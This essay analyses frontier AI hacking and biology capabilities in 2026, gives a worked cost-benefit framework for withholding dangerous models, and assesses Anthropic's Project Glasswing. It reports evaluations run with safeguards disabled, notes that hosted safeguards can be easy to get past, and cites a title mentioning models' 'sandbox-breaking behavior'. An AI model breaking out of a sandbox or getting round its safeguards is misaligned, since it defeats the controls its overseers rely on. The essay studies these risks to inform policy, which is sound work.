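Mythos 5.2's lead in finding flaws is modest. In an Anthropic test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, it rediscovered 89.6%, against 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). As Carlini and colleagues had pointed out in April, a model taking this kind of test may simply remember a published flaw. Better evidence comes from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Its engineer Brian Grinstead said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the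 discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, even though each earlier round of searching had left fewer and subtler bugs. An unnamed security firm also told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found.

OpenAI's models have overcome one of the main limits of the April tests. AISI built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took it over in every completed run, without human help, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results. Still, these results make it hard to argue that models only succeed against networks designed to be broken into.

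Open-weight models, which have no reliable safeguards, have also improved quickly. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with other models on tasks including ExploitBench. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

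Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October, and Moonshot published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the older ones, though neither model completed the hardest. Moonshot had tried to make K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing material on cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web reported in October that this lowered its score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, leaving most of the ability in place.

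About five months after Mythos 5 launched, anyone could download a comparable model. That is in line with AISI's estimate in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a similar gap using Epoch AI's index. On these figures, an ability that only a few companies have will be available to anyone with enough computers about half a year later.

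### Biology

Researchers have run proper uplift trials in biology, and the results depend heavily on whether people had to write something or make something.

Models help people a lot with written and computer-based biology tasks. In a trial described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult biology questions and computer-based problems. Beginners with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they did better than experts on three of the four tests with expert scores.

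The help was much harder to detect in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either AI models or only the internet on harmless tasks that resembled the steps of producing a virus. About four people with models (5.2%) completed the main sequence, compared with about five with only the internet (6.6%). The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range ran from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62, a large benefit.

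This trial doesn't rule out that models help. So few people finished in either group that only a very large difference would have been visible, and the models dated from mid-2025. It does show that good scores on written tests don't prove that someone could do the work. Laboratory trials can reveal what written tests can't, such as whether a person will contaminate a sample, misread a result or give up after the third failed attempt. But they have to use safe materials and stop after a limited time, and their volunteers lack the motivation of someone who has decided to commit mass murder and might keep trying for years.

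Developers have had to judge newer models with less direct evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic thought, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new kind of weapon.

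*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an Anthropic exercise in which participants worked with Mythos 5.2 on research problems, one of which involved viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5, and 27 of the 32 participants said that without it they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing papers and analysing data, but it cited work that was only superficially relevant and mistook small variations on existing research for new ideas.

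The time savings are guesses by graders and participants, since nobody attempted the same problems without the model. They are evidence that the model speeds up research on paper, and the feasibility scores suggest how far that research is from a working result. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 probably doesn't reach the threshold of replacing rare experts. But he complains that the company hasn't said what score would reach it, and he doubts that exercises like this will give warning before a later model does.

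For biology, the comparison with a weapon rests more on expert judgement than on what models have been shown to do. A developer might reasonably act on that judgement, given how bad a successful attack could be, but shouldn't present it as the same kind of evidence as a test in which a model took over a network in every run.

### Attacks in autumn 2026

Laboratory tests show what a model could do for an attacker. By autumn 2026 there was also some evidence of what attackers were doing with models, although it was patchier than the test results.

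The simplest figures available are counts of software flaws, not attacks. Epoch AI found that more than 3.5 times as many serious vulnerabilities were recorded in June 2026 as in any month before Mythos Preview was announced. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities of all kinds had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Many of these reports come from people trying to fix software, so the increase is partly good news.

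VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, so attackers are not using most of what AI turns up. But because the total has grown so much, a steady share means more exploited flaws. If attackers exploited 1.4% of 100,000 flaws, that would be about 1,400, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. The share also doesn't measure how often attackers used each flaw, and a single flaw in popular software can affect thousands of organisations.

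Officials who track attacks directly did see an increase. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate had risen almost eightfold. On 5 December the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek.

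None of these figures measures uplift, because nobody knows how many of the attacks would have happened without AI. The Japanese count covers every breach by unauthorised access. Investigators think many of these involved AI, but the number of reports can also rise when one supplier's failure exposes dozens of its customers. The British account is the most useful because it describes how the attackers worked. They combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They mostly gained speed and volume against badly protected targets, much as AISI's first tests would have suggested.

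The British rise also began in September, two months before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. So criminals were getting useful help from weaker open models and resold accounts before anyone could download a model comparable to Mythos 5.

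## When is it right to keep a dangerous technology from the public?

A model that helps criminals may still do more good than harm if released to the public, because it also helps people repair software, and the criminals might have managed nearly as well with another tool. So evidence that a model is dangerous isn't enough to decide whether its developer should withhold it. Biologists and philosophers argued about this kind of problem long before AI companies faced it, because scientists sometimes discover things that could help someone commit murder.

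### The dual-use dilemma

In 2001 Australian scientists published an accidental discovery. They had added a gene to a mild mousepox virus, hoping to make an infectious contraceptive for the mice that periodically overrun parts of Australia. The altered virus instead killed even vaccinated mice, and people worried that someone might alter smallpox in the same way.

Miller and Selgelid (2007) use this case to explain the dilemma in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*. A researcher who intends only good still has to consider what other people may do with the results. Miller and Selgelid start with a presumption in favour of research, because knowledge is good in itself and leads to other goods such as health. They then estimate a project's danger by multiplying the probability of a bad outcome by its severity, and weigh that danger against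 the benefits.

Miller and Selgelid also imagine a case in which secrecy is clearly right. A researcher discovers a simple technique for turning a microbe into an untreatable one that spreads and kills like smallpox. They think scientists should restrict that knowledge at least until a vaccine or treatment is widely available, and meanwhile share it in confidence with the people who could develop one.

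Some scientists have denied that such decisions are their responsibility. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, answers them by comparing scientists to arms makers. Most people think a company selling weapons should consider whether a customer will misuse them, and they expect the same of a company selling household chemicals that can be made into illegal drugs. Knowledge is a tool too, so scientists need a special reason to ignore how others will use it. Of the reasons Douglas considers, he thinks the best is that society can divide up moral work and leave this part to others, but that even this excuses scientists from very little. The excuse is weaker for an AI developer than for a physicist, because the developer sells the tool itself.

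The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it (*Information Hazards*, 2011). One type is a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. A general idea can also be dangerous without any details, as can drawing attention to something already known.

An AI model can pose all of these hazards. Its weights are data. Once one company has shown that a model can take over a computer network, its rivals know it is possible. And when a company announces that its model is too dangerous to release, it tells criminals what kind of tool to look for. Withholding the model doesn't reduce that last hazard, and publicising the decision makes it slightly worse.

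### A test, with invented numbers

A developer is right to withhold a model if the expected harm this prevents is greater than the benefits people lose, including the benefit of using it for defence. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability.

The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that a million people would use a model in a year, and that 10 of them would attempt an attack costing $100 billion. Without the model, each attacker has a 0.1% chance of success. With it, each has a 1% chance, so release adds 0.9 percentage points per attacker:

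10 × 0.9% × $100 billion = $9 billion

If withholding the model costs $1 billion in lost benefits, the developer should withhold it, because the gain is $8 billion, or $8,000 for each person who would have used the model.

Suppose some of the attackers could use another model that is just as good. If their share is *s*, withholding averts only 9(1 − *s*) billion dollars of harm, which equals the $1 billion cost of withholding when *s* is about 89%. If nine of the ten attackers have a substitute, withholding averts $0.9 billion of harm and costs $1 billion, so the developer should release the model.

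Experience would be a poor guide to whether the developer had chosen well. If the ten attackers act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is about 1% without the model and 9.6% with it. A developer that released the model would probably see no attack and could easily conclude that the critics had overreacted, even though releasing it was a bad decision on these numbers.

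The answer also changes quickly when the guesses do:

| Change to the example | Harm added by release | Share of attackers with a substitute at which withholding stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9 billion | 89% |
| 1 attacker instead of 10 | $0.9 billion | Never pays |
| Model raises each chance to 0.5%, not 1% | $4 billion | 75% |
| Attack costs $10 billion, not $100 billion | $0.9 billion | Never pays |
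| Attack costs $1 trillion | $90 billion | 99% |
| Lost benefits of $5 billion, not $1 billion | $9 billion | 44% |

Errors in these estimates also multiply. If the number of attackers, the added chance of success and the damage are each three times too high, the true figure is about $0.3 billion. If each is three times too low, it is $243 billion. Nobody knows to within a factor of three how many people would attempt mass murder with a given model.

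Miller and Selgelid themselves warned against too much confidence in the probabilities their own method uses, and doubted that anyone could have predicted the mousepox result. They added that terrorists and security services react to each other, so the probabilities change while someone is calculating them.

The test is still useful because it shows where people disagree. Researchers can measure some of the inputs, such as how much a model helps a beginner or whether a rival model does equally well, but the number of attackers is mostly a guess. A developer that withholds a model should say which guesses it relied on, and a critic who thinks the decision absurd should say which of them are wrong.

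The example also leaves out a middle course. Miller and Selgelid prefer to escape a dilemma where possible, for instance by publishing a finding without the details needed to repeat it. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* (2025) likewise asks scientists to consider whether another approach would bring similar benefits at less risk. For a hosted model, the obvious alternative is release with safeguards. If the safeguards stop 80% of the attackers from getting any help, public release adds $1.8 billion of expected harm, and withholding is still the better choice. But if half of the attackers also have a substitute, the added harm falls to $0.9 billion, and the developer should release the model with its safeguards on. Complete withholding should therefore be compared with release under the best available safeguards, which makes it harder to justify than a comparison with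 release without any.

### When the possible damage has no limit

Bostrom later proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world gets far better at preventing their use. He asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. Among billions of people, somebody would want to use one, and no government today could watch everyone closely enough to prevent that. He thinks such a world would need much more preventive policing and much stronger global governance.

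If a model might give people that kind of power, the developer should almost always withhold it under this test. Suppose the end of civilisation would cost $1 quadrillion, which is again an invented number. If release raises a single attacker's chance of causing it by one in a million, that adds $1 billion of expected harm, which equals the whole benefit of release in the example. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance from zero, so the argument could justify withholding almost anything.

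In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that Bostrom doesn't claim our world is in fact vulnerable, though many people in technology believe that small groups can do more and more damage. Hanson had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or any of the other usual examples. He also worries that extreme cases lead to bad policy, just as lawyers say bad cases make bad law.

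The rise in AI-assisted hacking in autumn 2026 doesn't supply the missing data series, since British officials found that the attacks were not new in kind. But past data can't rule out a danger that comes from a new ability. It is reasonable to give the worst cases some weight if there is evidence that a particular model makes them more likely. That evidence has to be more than an imagined catastrophe, such as a trial in which beginners use the model to complete laboratory work they otherwise couldn't.

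Even if Bostrom is right, his hypothesis gives limited support to a company that withholds one model. If a technology let ordinary people destroy cities, withholding it would protect the public only until another company released it. The hypothesis is mainly an argument for governments to act together.

### Whether release helps attackers or defenders more

The $1 billion of lost benefits in the example includes some defence, and defence can matter much more than that. If defenders used the released model so well that each attacker's chance of success fell from 1% to 0.3%, release would add only $2 billion of expected harm. If they brought it below the original 0.1%, release would make everyone safer, and the case for withholding would disappear. (Anyone who counts defence this way has to take it out of the $1 billion, or it counts twice.)

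Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the factors that determine when it is right to keep a dangerous technology from the public. They were writing about publishing AI research, after OpenAI had delayed releasing its text-writing model GPT-2, but most of their reasoning also applies to releasing models.

To judge how much publication would help attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe ask who could use the knowledge and who would have had it anyway. Experts at a foreign intelligence service may discover it for themselves, and a complete amateur may be unable to do anything with it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but unable to discover it, a range of ability Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". More people fall into this zone when the knowledge takes little skill to use, as with ready-made code for breaking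 into a computer. An AI agent that carries out the whole attack would bring in even more.

How much publication helps defenders depends on whether a fix exists and how cheaply it can reach everyone who needs it. Software does well on both counts, since a company can send out a patch over the internet. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, and they had a point, because mechanical locks can't be updated remotely. Some viruses have no vaccine. Nuclear research is worse still, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

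Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make people less safe in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason was that AI is often used to exploit social habits rather than faulty code. Criminals had already used a computer-generated voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People recognise each other by voice, and that habit would be hard to change.

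Models such as Mythos Preview are a different case because the main worry is about software, where this framework usually favours disclosure once the software's maker has had time to prepare a fix. The framework assumes that users then install the fix fairly quickly, but Mythos Preview can exploit a newly published flaw faster than many companies install the fix. This supports giving defenders a head start, but not keeping the model from them. A small business that can't get the model is in a worse position than a bank that can.

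### Substitutes and marginal risk

The share of attackers with a substitute matters so much in the example because withholding a model can prevent only the harm that the model would add. Researchers call this added harm marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to assess it for open-weight models. An analyst should first identify the threat and the likely attackers, then establish how great the risk already is and what defences exist. The analyst should next examine the evidence that open models add risk, then assess how easily defenders could respond, and should also state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

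They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They said those six hadn't shown by themselves that open models increased the danger, though this didn't make the studies wrong. For example, a model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds little danger, and an email filter may catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it.

The method doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from open image models that people use to make fake sexual pictures of others without their consent. Image-editing software could already do this, but the new models made it much easier for people with no skill, and many of those models ran on a phone or laptop. The marginal risk from using open models to find flaws in software seemed low. That judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the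 best tools and would use them, and that better models wouldn't change the balance between attack and defence very much. It was reasonable in February 2024, but after the tests and attacks of 2026 a developer would have to assess the risk again.

Choosing what to compare a new model with is hard. A new open-weight model may add a lot to what people can do with a search engine, but almost nothing to what they can do with last month's open-weight model. It may also add little to a hosted model whose safeguards are easy to get past, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe. Harmless users may also be able to use the substitute, in which case they lose less if the new model is withheld. The example ignores this, so it fits best when the substitute is something like a stolen account, which a criminal will use but a hospital won't.

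Shevlane and Dafoe disagree with part of this approach. They accept that it matters whether attackers could make the discovery themselves, but they would leave out the arguments that another researcher will soon publish the same thing and that a paper adds little to what is already in print. In their view, researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

It is right to exclude the argument that withholding a model is pointless because others will release theirs. Suppose ten developers have equally good models and all release them for this reason. The $9 billion of expected harm then follows from a prediction that they made true themselves. But the second exclusion goes too far for AI models, because withholding a model protects nobody if anyone can already download an equally capable one.

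Still, there is a good reason for the second exclusion. If ten successive releases each raised an attacker's chance of success by 0.09 percentage points, no affordable trial would detect any single increase, and each developer could report that its model made no measurable difference. Together, the releases would add the whole $9 billion. A developer should therefore compare its model with what was available a year or two ago as well as with last month's best alternative.

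Kapoor and colleagues say that their method for assessing marginal risk doesn't weigh the benefits of release against the risks or account for the downsides of withholding, and that it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. A finding of high marginal risk is therefore not enough on its own to justify withholding a model.

### Ten developers and one mistake

So far the example has had one developer, but several companies may have similar models, and a bad release by any of them is enough to cause the harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, examine groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. They assume that all the members want what is best for everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, the group will still take the step more often than it should, because the member who most overestimates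 the benefits can take it alone.

Suppose that ten developers should all withhold their models, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release. The chance that all ten decide correctly is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one releases is about 65%. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

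Unlike these imaginary developers, real ones read the same research and hire from one another, so their mistakes won't be independent. If all ten always made the same mistake together, the chance of a wrong release would be only 10%. Real developers also earn money from releasing models, which the assumption of pure altruism leaves out. If that raised each developer's chance of a wrong release to 20%, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one released would be about 89%.

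If a developer is about to publish a model's weights and well-informed rivals have held back similar models, it should treat their restraint as evidence that it has missed something. It should at least find out their reasons first. A hosted release needs less of this caution because the company can still withdraw the model.

Withholding can be worthwhile despite the curse. There is a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine releases anyway, and a 39% chance that none does. If none does, withholding averts the full $9 billion, so on average it averts about $3.5 billion, well above the $1 billion cost. The probability that somebody else will release has to be very high before it justifies releasing first.

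Deferring to others can also do harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, complains that people invoke the curse to stop others from doing things that might cause harm. The complaint has some merit. Suppose that a release would be good and that any of ten developers can veto it. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 65% chance that the public never gets the model. A general rule of deferring to the most cautious company would replace the risk of harmful releases with the risk of blocking good ones. It makes more sense to require agreement for irreversible steps, like publishing the weights of a model with dangerous biological abilities, and to let each developer decide on the rest, even if some decide wrongly.

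### Objections of principle

The test weighs harms against benefits, but some people think that withholding a technology would be wrong even if the benefits of withholding it outweighed the harms. Miller and Selgelid acknowledge that such a test may give too little weight to rights.

Miller and Selgelid regard freedom of inquiry as a human right. Because people seek the truth by reasoning with others, the right covers sharing results as well as having thoughts. But they think the right to life can override it, provided that the censor has a specific reason to expect serious misuse of the particular work.

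A company that withholds its own model censors nobody, since it is free not to publish. Douglas separates the claim that the state should leave scientists alone from the claim that scientists may ignore how people will use their work. Defenders of science often conflate the two. A developer can accept the first claim and still decide that it ought to withhold a model.

Withholding a model makes other people's research harder. Kapoor and colleagues point out that many studies of how models work require the weights. Filters can also block legitimate projects, such as one that simulated human behaviour, including abusive speech. Nobody can repeat an experiment on a model that a company has retired. A developer can answer much of this objection by giving vetted researchers access, as long as it doesn't use the vetting to keep out its critics.

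**Adults' claim to tools that others have.** In the worked example, withholding the model costs each of the 999,990 harmless users about $1,000 because of what the other ten might do. They might accept this as bad luck if nobody could use the model, but it is harder to accept when a large bank has it.

In fast.ai's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard fears that restricting AI models will divide society into "haves" and "have-nots". He argues that if AI is only modestly powerful, special restrictions are unnecessary because ordinary law can deal with misuse, and that if it becomes extremely powerful, restrictions will give a few companies more power than any state. Everyone else will then try to steal the models or get them through bribery. He would rather regulate dangerous uses, secure sensitive places such as chemical laboratories, and trust that most people will use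 powerful models to create and protect.

Howard's two cases leave out many possibilities between them. A model can be good enough to help a gang shut down a hospital without making its owner stronger than a government, and the models of 2026 are roughly at that level. Withholding such a model for some months won't return society to feudalism. His trust in the public is also better justified for software, where millions of people can help find and fix flaws, than for a virus that has no vaccine. His essay is mainly against licensing laws, which would bind every developer, so his argument applies less to a company's decision about its own product.

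Still, Howard is right that the unfairness grows as models become more powerful. People have a claim to equal treatment, which is strongest when the tool would help them protect themselves from someone who already has it, and weaker when their having it would put strangers at risk. A fair system of vetted access would therefore be as ready to admit a small clinic that needs to check its own computers as it is to admit a famous company, even though the clinic is a less profitable customer and takes as long to vet.

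Nobody elected an AI company to decide what the public may use. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the developer of a closed model alone decides what counts as acceptable behaviour for it, and that a choice with such wide effects should reflect more people's views.

However, the company can't avoid deciding. It has no mandate to release the model either, and release may expose people to a risk they never agreed to. In *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, the philosopher John Forge argues that some duties come with a role. A railway guard, unlike a passenger on the platform, must check the doors before the train leaves. He thinks scientists have a similar duty to consider where their work may lead. On this view, the developer must look for dangers because it is the one that would release the model, but this duty doesn't give it the right to make the final decision.

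There are good reasons not to let an AI developer make the final decision about whether to keep its model from the public. Miller and Selgelid observe that the mousepox scientists couldn't know how likely terrorists were to obtain smallpox, because that information was secret. Scientists also want to publish, and companies want profits. An AI developer is in much the same position. It may know its model better than anyone, but an intelligence service knows more about who is planning an attack. The developer earns money from releasing a model widely, and it can also earn money and prestige from selling a supposedly dangerous one to selected customers.

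Miller and Selgelid compare five ways to divide the decision, from leaving it to individual scientists to giving the government final control. They reject both extremes. Individual scientists lack the necessary information and have conflicts of interest, while governments tend to care too much about security and to extend their own control. A government may even want dangerous research to go ahead in secret. Miller and Selgelid think two intermediate arrangements could work. One combines committees at research institutions with compulsory licensing, training and security checks. The other creates an independent authority of scientists, security experts and ethicists, which decides what research may go ahead and what scientists may publish.

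Howard would object to the authority because he thinks a board that licensed AI models might become the most powerful body in the world. That worry is serious for a board that could stop anyone from training a model, but much less serious for one that could review a company's decision to withhold a particular model, hear from the people it shut out, and order the company to justify the decision again a few months later. The lack of a mandate is a good argument for that kind of outside check, but not for releasing everything until the check exists.

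### Delay and permanent withholding

All of these objections are weaker against a delay than against a permanent ban. A researcher who waits three months for a model loses less than one who never gets it, and a company that must soon give everyone access gains less power from deciding who gets it first.

A delay averts harm while it lasts and gives defenders time to reduce the harm that follows. If the developer in the example waits six months, users lose $0.5 billion, but the world avoids $4.5 billion of expected harm, provided no attacker has a substitute. If defenders do nothing in the meantime, expected harm then resumes at $9 billion a year. If they fix enough systems to halve it, the delay prevents another $4.5 billion of expected harm in every year that the improvement lasts.

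Substitutes limit how long a delay is worthwhile. If the share of attackers who have one rises steadily from zero to 100% over six months, and ordinary users gain nothing from the substitutes, the developer should release the model after a little more than five months, when the share passes 89%. That schedule is invented too, but it is close to AISI's estimate that open-weight models trailed the leading models in hacking by four to seven months. A plan to keep hacking abilities from the public permanently would make sense only if there were some reason to expect rivals to stop catching up.

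In biology, a fixed delay helps little if there is still no vaccine when it ends, which is why Miller and Selgelid would restrict knowledge of their imaginary microbe until a defence is widely available. For some diseases, that could take decades or never happen. It would be hard to justify keeping a whole model from the public for that long, given everything else it can do, but much easier to justify a filter that blocks one dangerous subject. Only a hosted model can have a reliable filter, so a developer has more reason to wait before publishing weights.

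A developer that announces a delay in releasing a model to the public should say what would end it. For a model that finds software flaws, the delay might end a fixed period after fixes for the most serious flaws are released, so that people have time to install them. Without such a condition, outsiders can't tell whether the company is giving defenders time to prepare or restricting access because it likes choosing its customers.

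## What has withholding achieved, and at whose cost?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue whatever text a user typed, but published only a small version of it. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and messages impersonating others. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then, two computer scientists from Brown University had trained and published their own copy. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

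The feared harms came later, from better models. By the mid-2020s people were using chatbots to write spam, fake reviews and fraudulent emails in bulk. Political propagandists seem to have gained less than many predicted. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence campaigns, and that its models hadn't meaningfully increased the campaigns' audiences. GPT-2 was probably too weak to do much damage, so the nine-month delay caused little harm and probably prevented little. Mythos Preview was a more serious case, because outside testers confirmed that it had the abilities its developer was worried about.

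### From 50 partners to public release

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It also gave $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software. Anthropic didn't plan to offer Mythos Preview to everyone, but hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that blocked their most dangerous output. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Willison (2026) called the restriction bad news for people outside the programme, but a reasonable trade-off to give trusted teams more time.

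On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the additions, said that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release.

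A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It may have been able to do so because Fable 5's safeguards didn't have to be very precise. Anthropic had said it was hard to make safeguards both strong and precise, because defenders and attackers often ask for the same things. Fable 5 passed doubtful requests to a weaker model, so users whose requests were wrongly flagged got a worse answer instead of no answer. Approved defenders could use Mythos 5 instead. A few days after the release, a US government export order temporarily interrupted access to both models.

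Access to the newest version, Mythos 5.2, depends mainly on a person's profession. Security teams and life scientists can apply through separate verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Everyone else can use Fable 5.2, the same model with more safeguards. Anthropic withheld a Mythos-class model entirely from the public for only nine weeks, and has withheld some of its abilities ever since.

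### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The clearest gains came from companies that used Mythos Preview on their own code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Within about six weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic picked these examples, and it didn't say how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had fixed.

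Progress was slower in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Patching a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

Two counts from November differ widely on how many flaws maintainers had fixed. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws as of 2 November, 5,087 of them reported to maintainers, and 629 known patches. A week later, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, counted only 217 fixed flaws and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

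The two counts almost agree on the number of reports, so the dispute is about fixes. Garrity used Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings whose details stay hidden until a waiting period ends. If the company marks a flaw as fixed only when it reveals those details, the ledger will lag behind the patches. Garrity had noticed the same mismatch in September, when the dashboard listed 421 patches and the ledger 202. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he suspected poor record-keeping. He also traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic by November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Such records usually appear after a fix, so the count of 217 fixes is probably too low.

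The 629 patches fix only about 12% of the flaws reported, and they protect only the people who install them. In May the dashboard showed 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6%, according to a copy posted by Openwall (2026), a site for open-source security. Maintainers had since patched a larger share, but Anthropic was sending reports so quickly that the number without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

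Some of those reports were wrong, and ruling out false alarms leaves volunteer maintainers less time to fix real flaws. Anthropic says outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. The figure also leaves out the 3,225 reports, nearly two-thirds of the total, that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an outside check. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, received 45 reports. Of the 34 covered by VulnCheck's count, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity, and had yet to decide on nine.

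VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 recorded flaws, and argued that this undermined Anthropic's warnings of danger. The low number could equally mean that the programme worked, since maintainers heard about these flaws before criminals did. Telling which explanation is right would require a comparison with similar flaws that nobody reported.

Anthropic could have given the same partners the same free use of Mythos Preview while selling it to everyone else, so the fixes themselves aren't evidence that withholding the model was right. Withholding added a period in which defenders had the model and most attackers didn't.

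In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities through a product called Claude Security. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched in seven months in response to Anthropic's reports. These flaws may have been less serious, but Anthropic attributes the speed mainly to companies fixing their own code. Paying more people to check reports and write patches for open-source software might have achieved more than further improving the model that finds the flaws.

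### How long did the head start last?

The head start gained by withholding a model ends at different times for different people. A criminal willing to get past safeguards may need only a public model, while one who wants to avoid supervision has to wait for open weights. The table shows when comparable models reached each group.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Hacking ability |
|---|---|---|---|
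| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | The starting point for comparison |
| April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards | Second model to complete a British simulated attack |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public, with safeguards | Same class as Mythos, with hacking help restricted |
| June | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Anyone, as open weights | Similar at finding some flaws, weaker at attacks |
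| Late July | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Anyone, as open weights | Completed the British simulation in 1 of 10 attempts |
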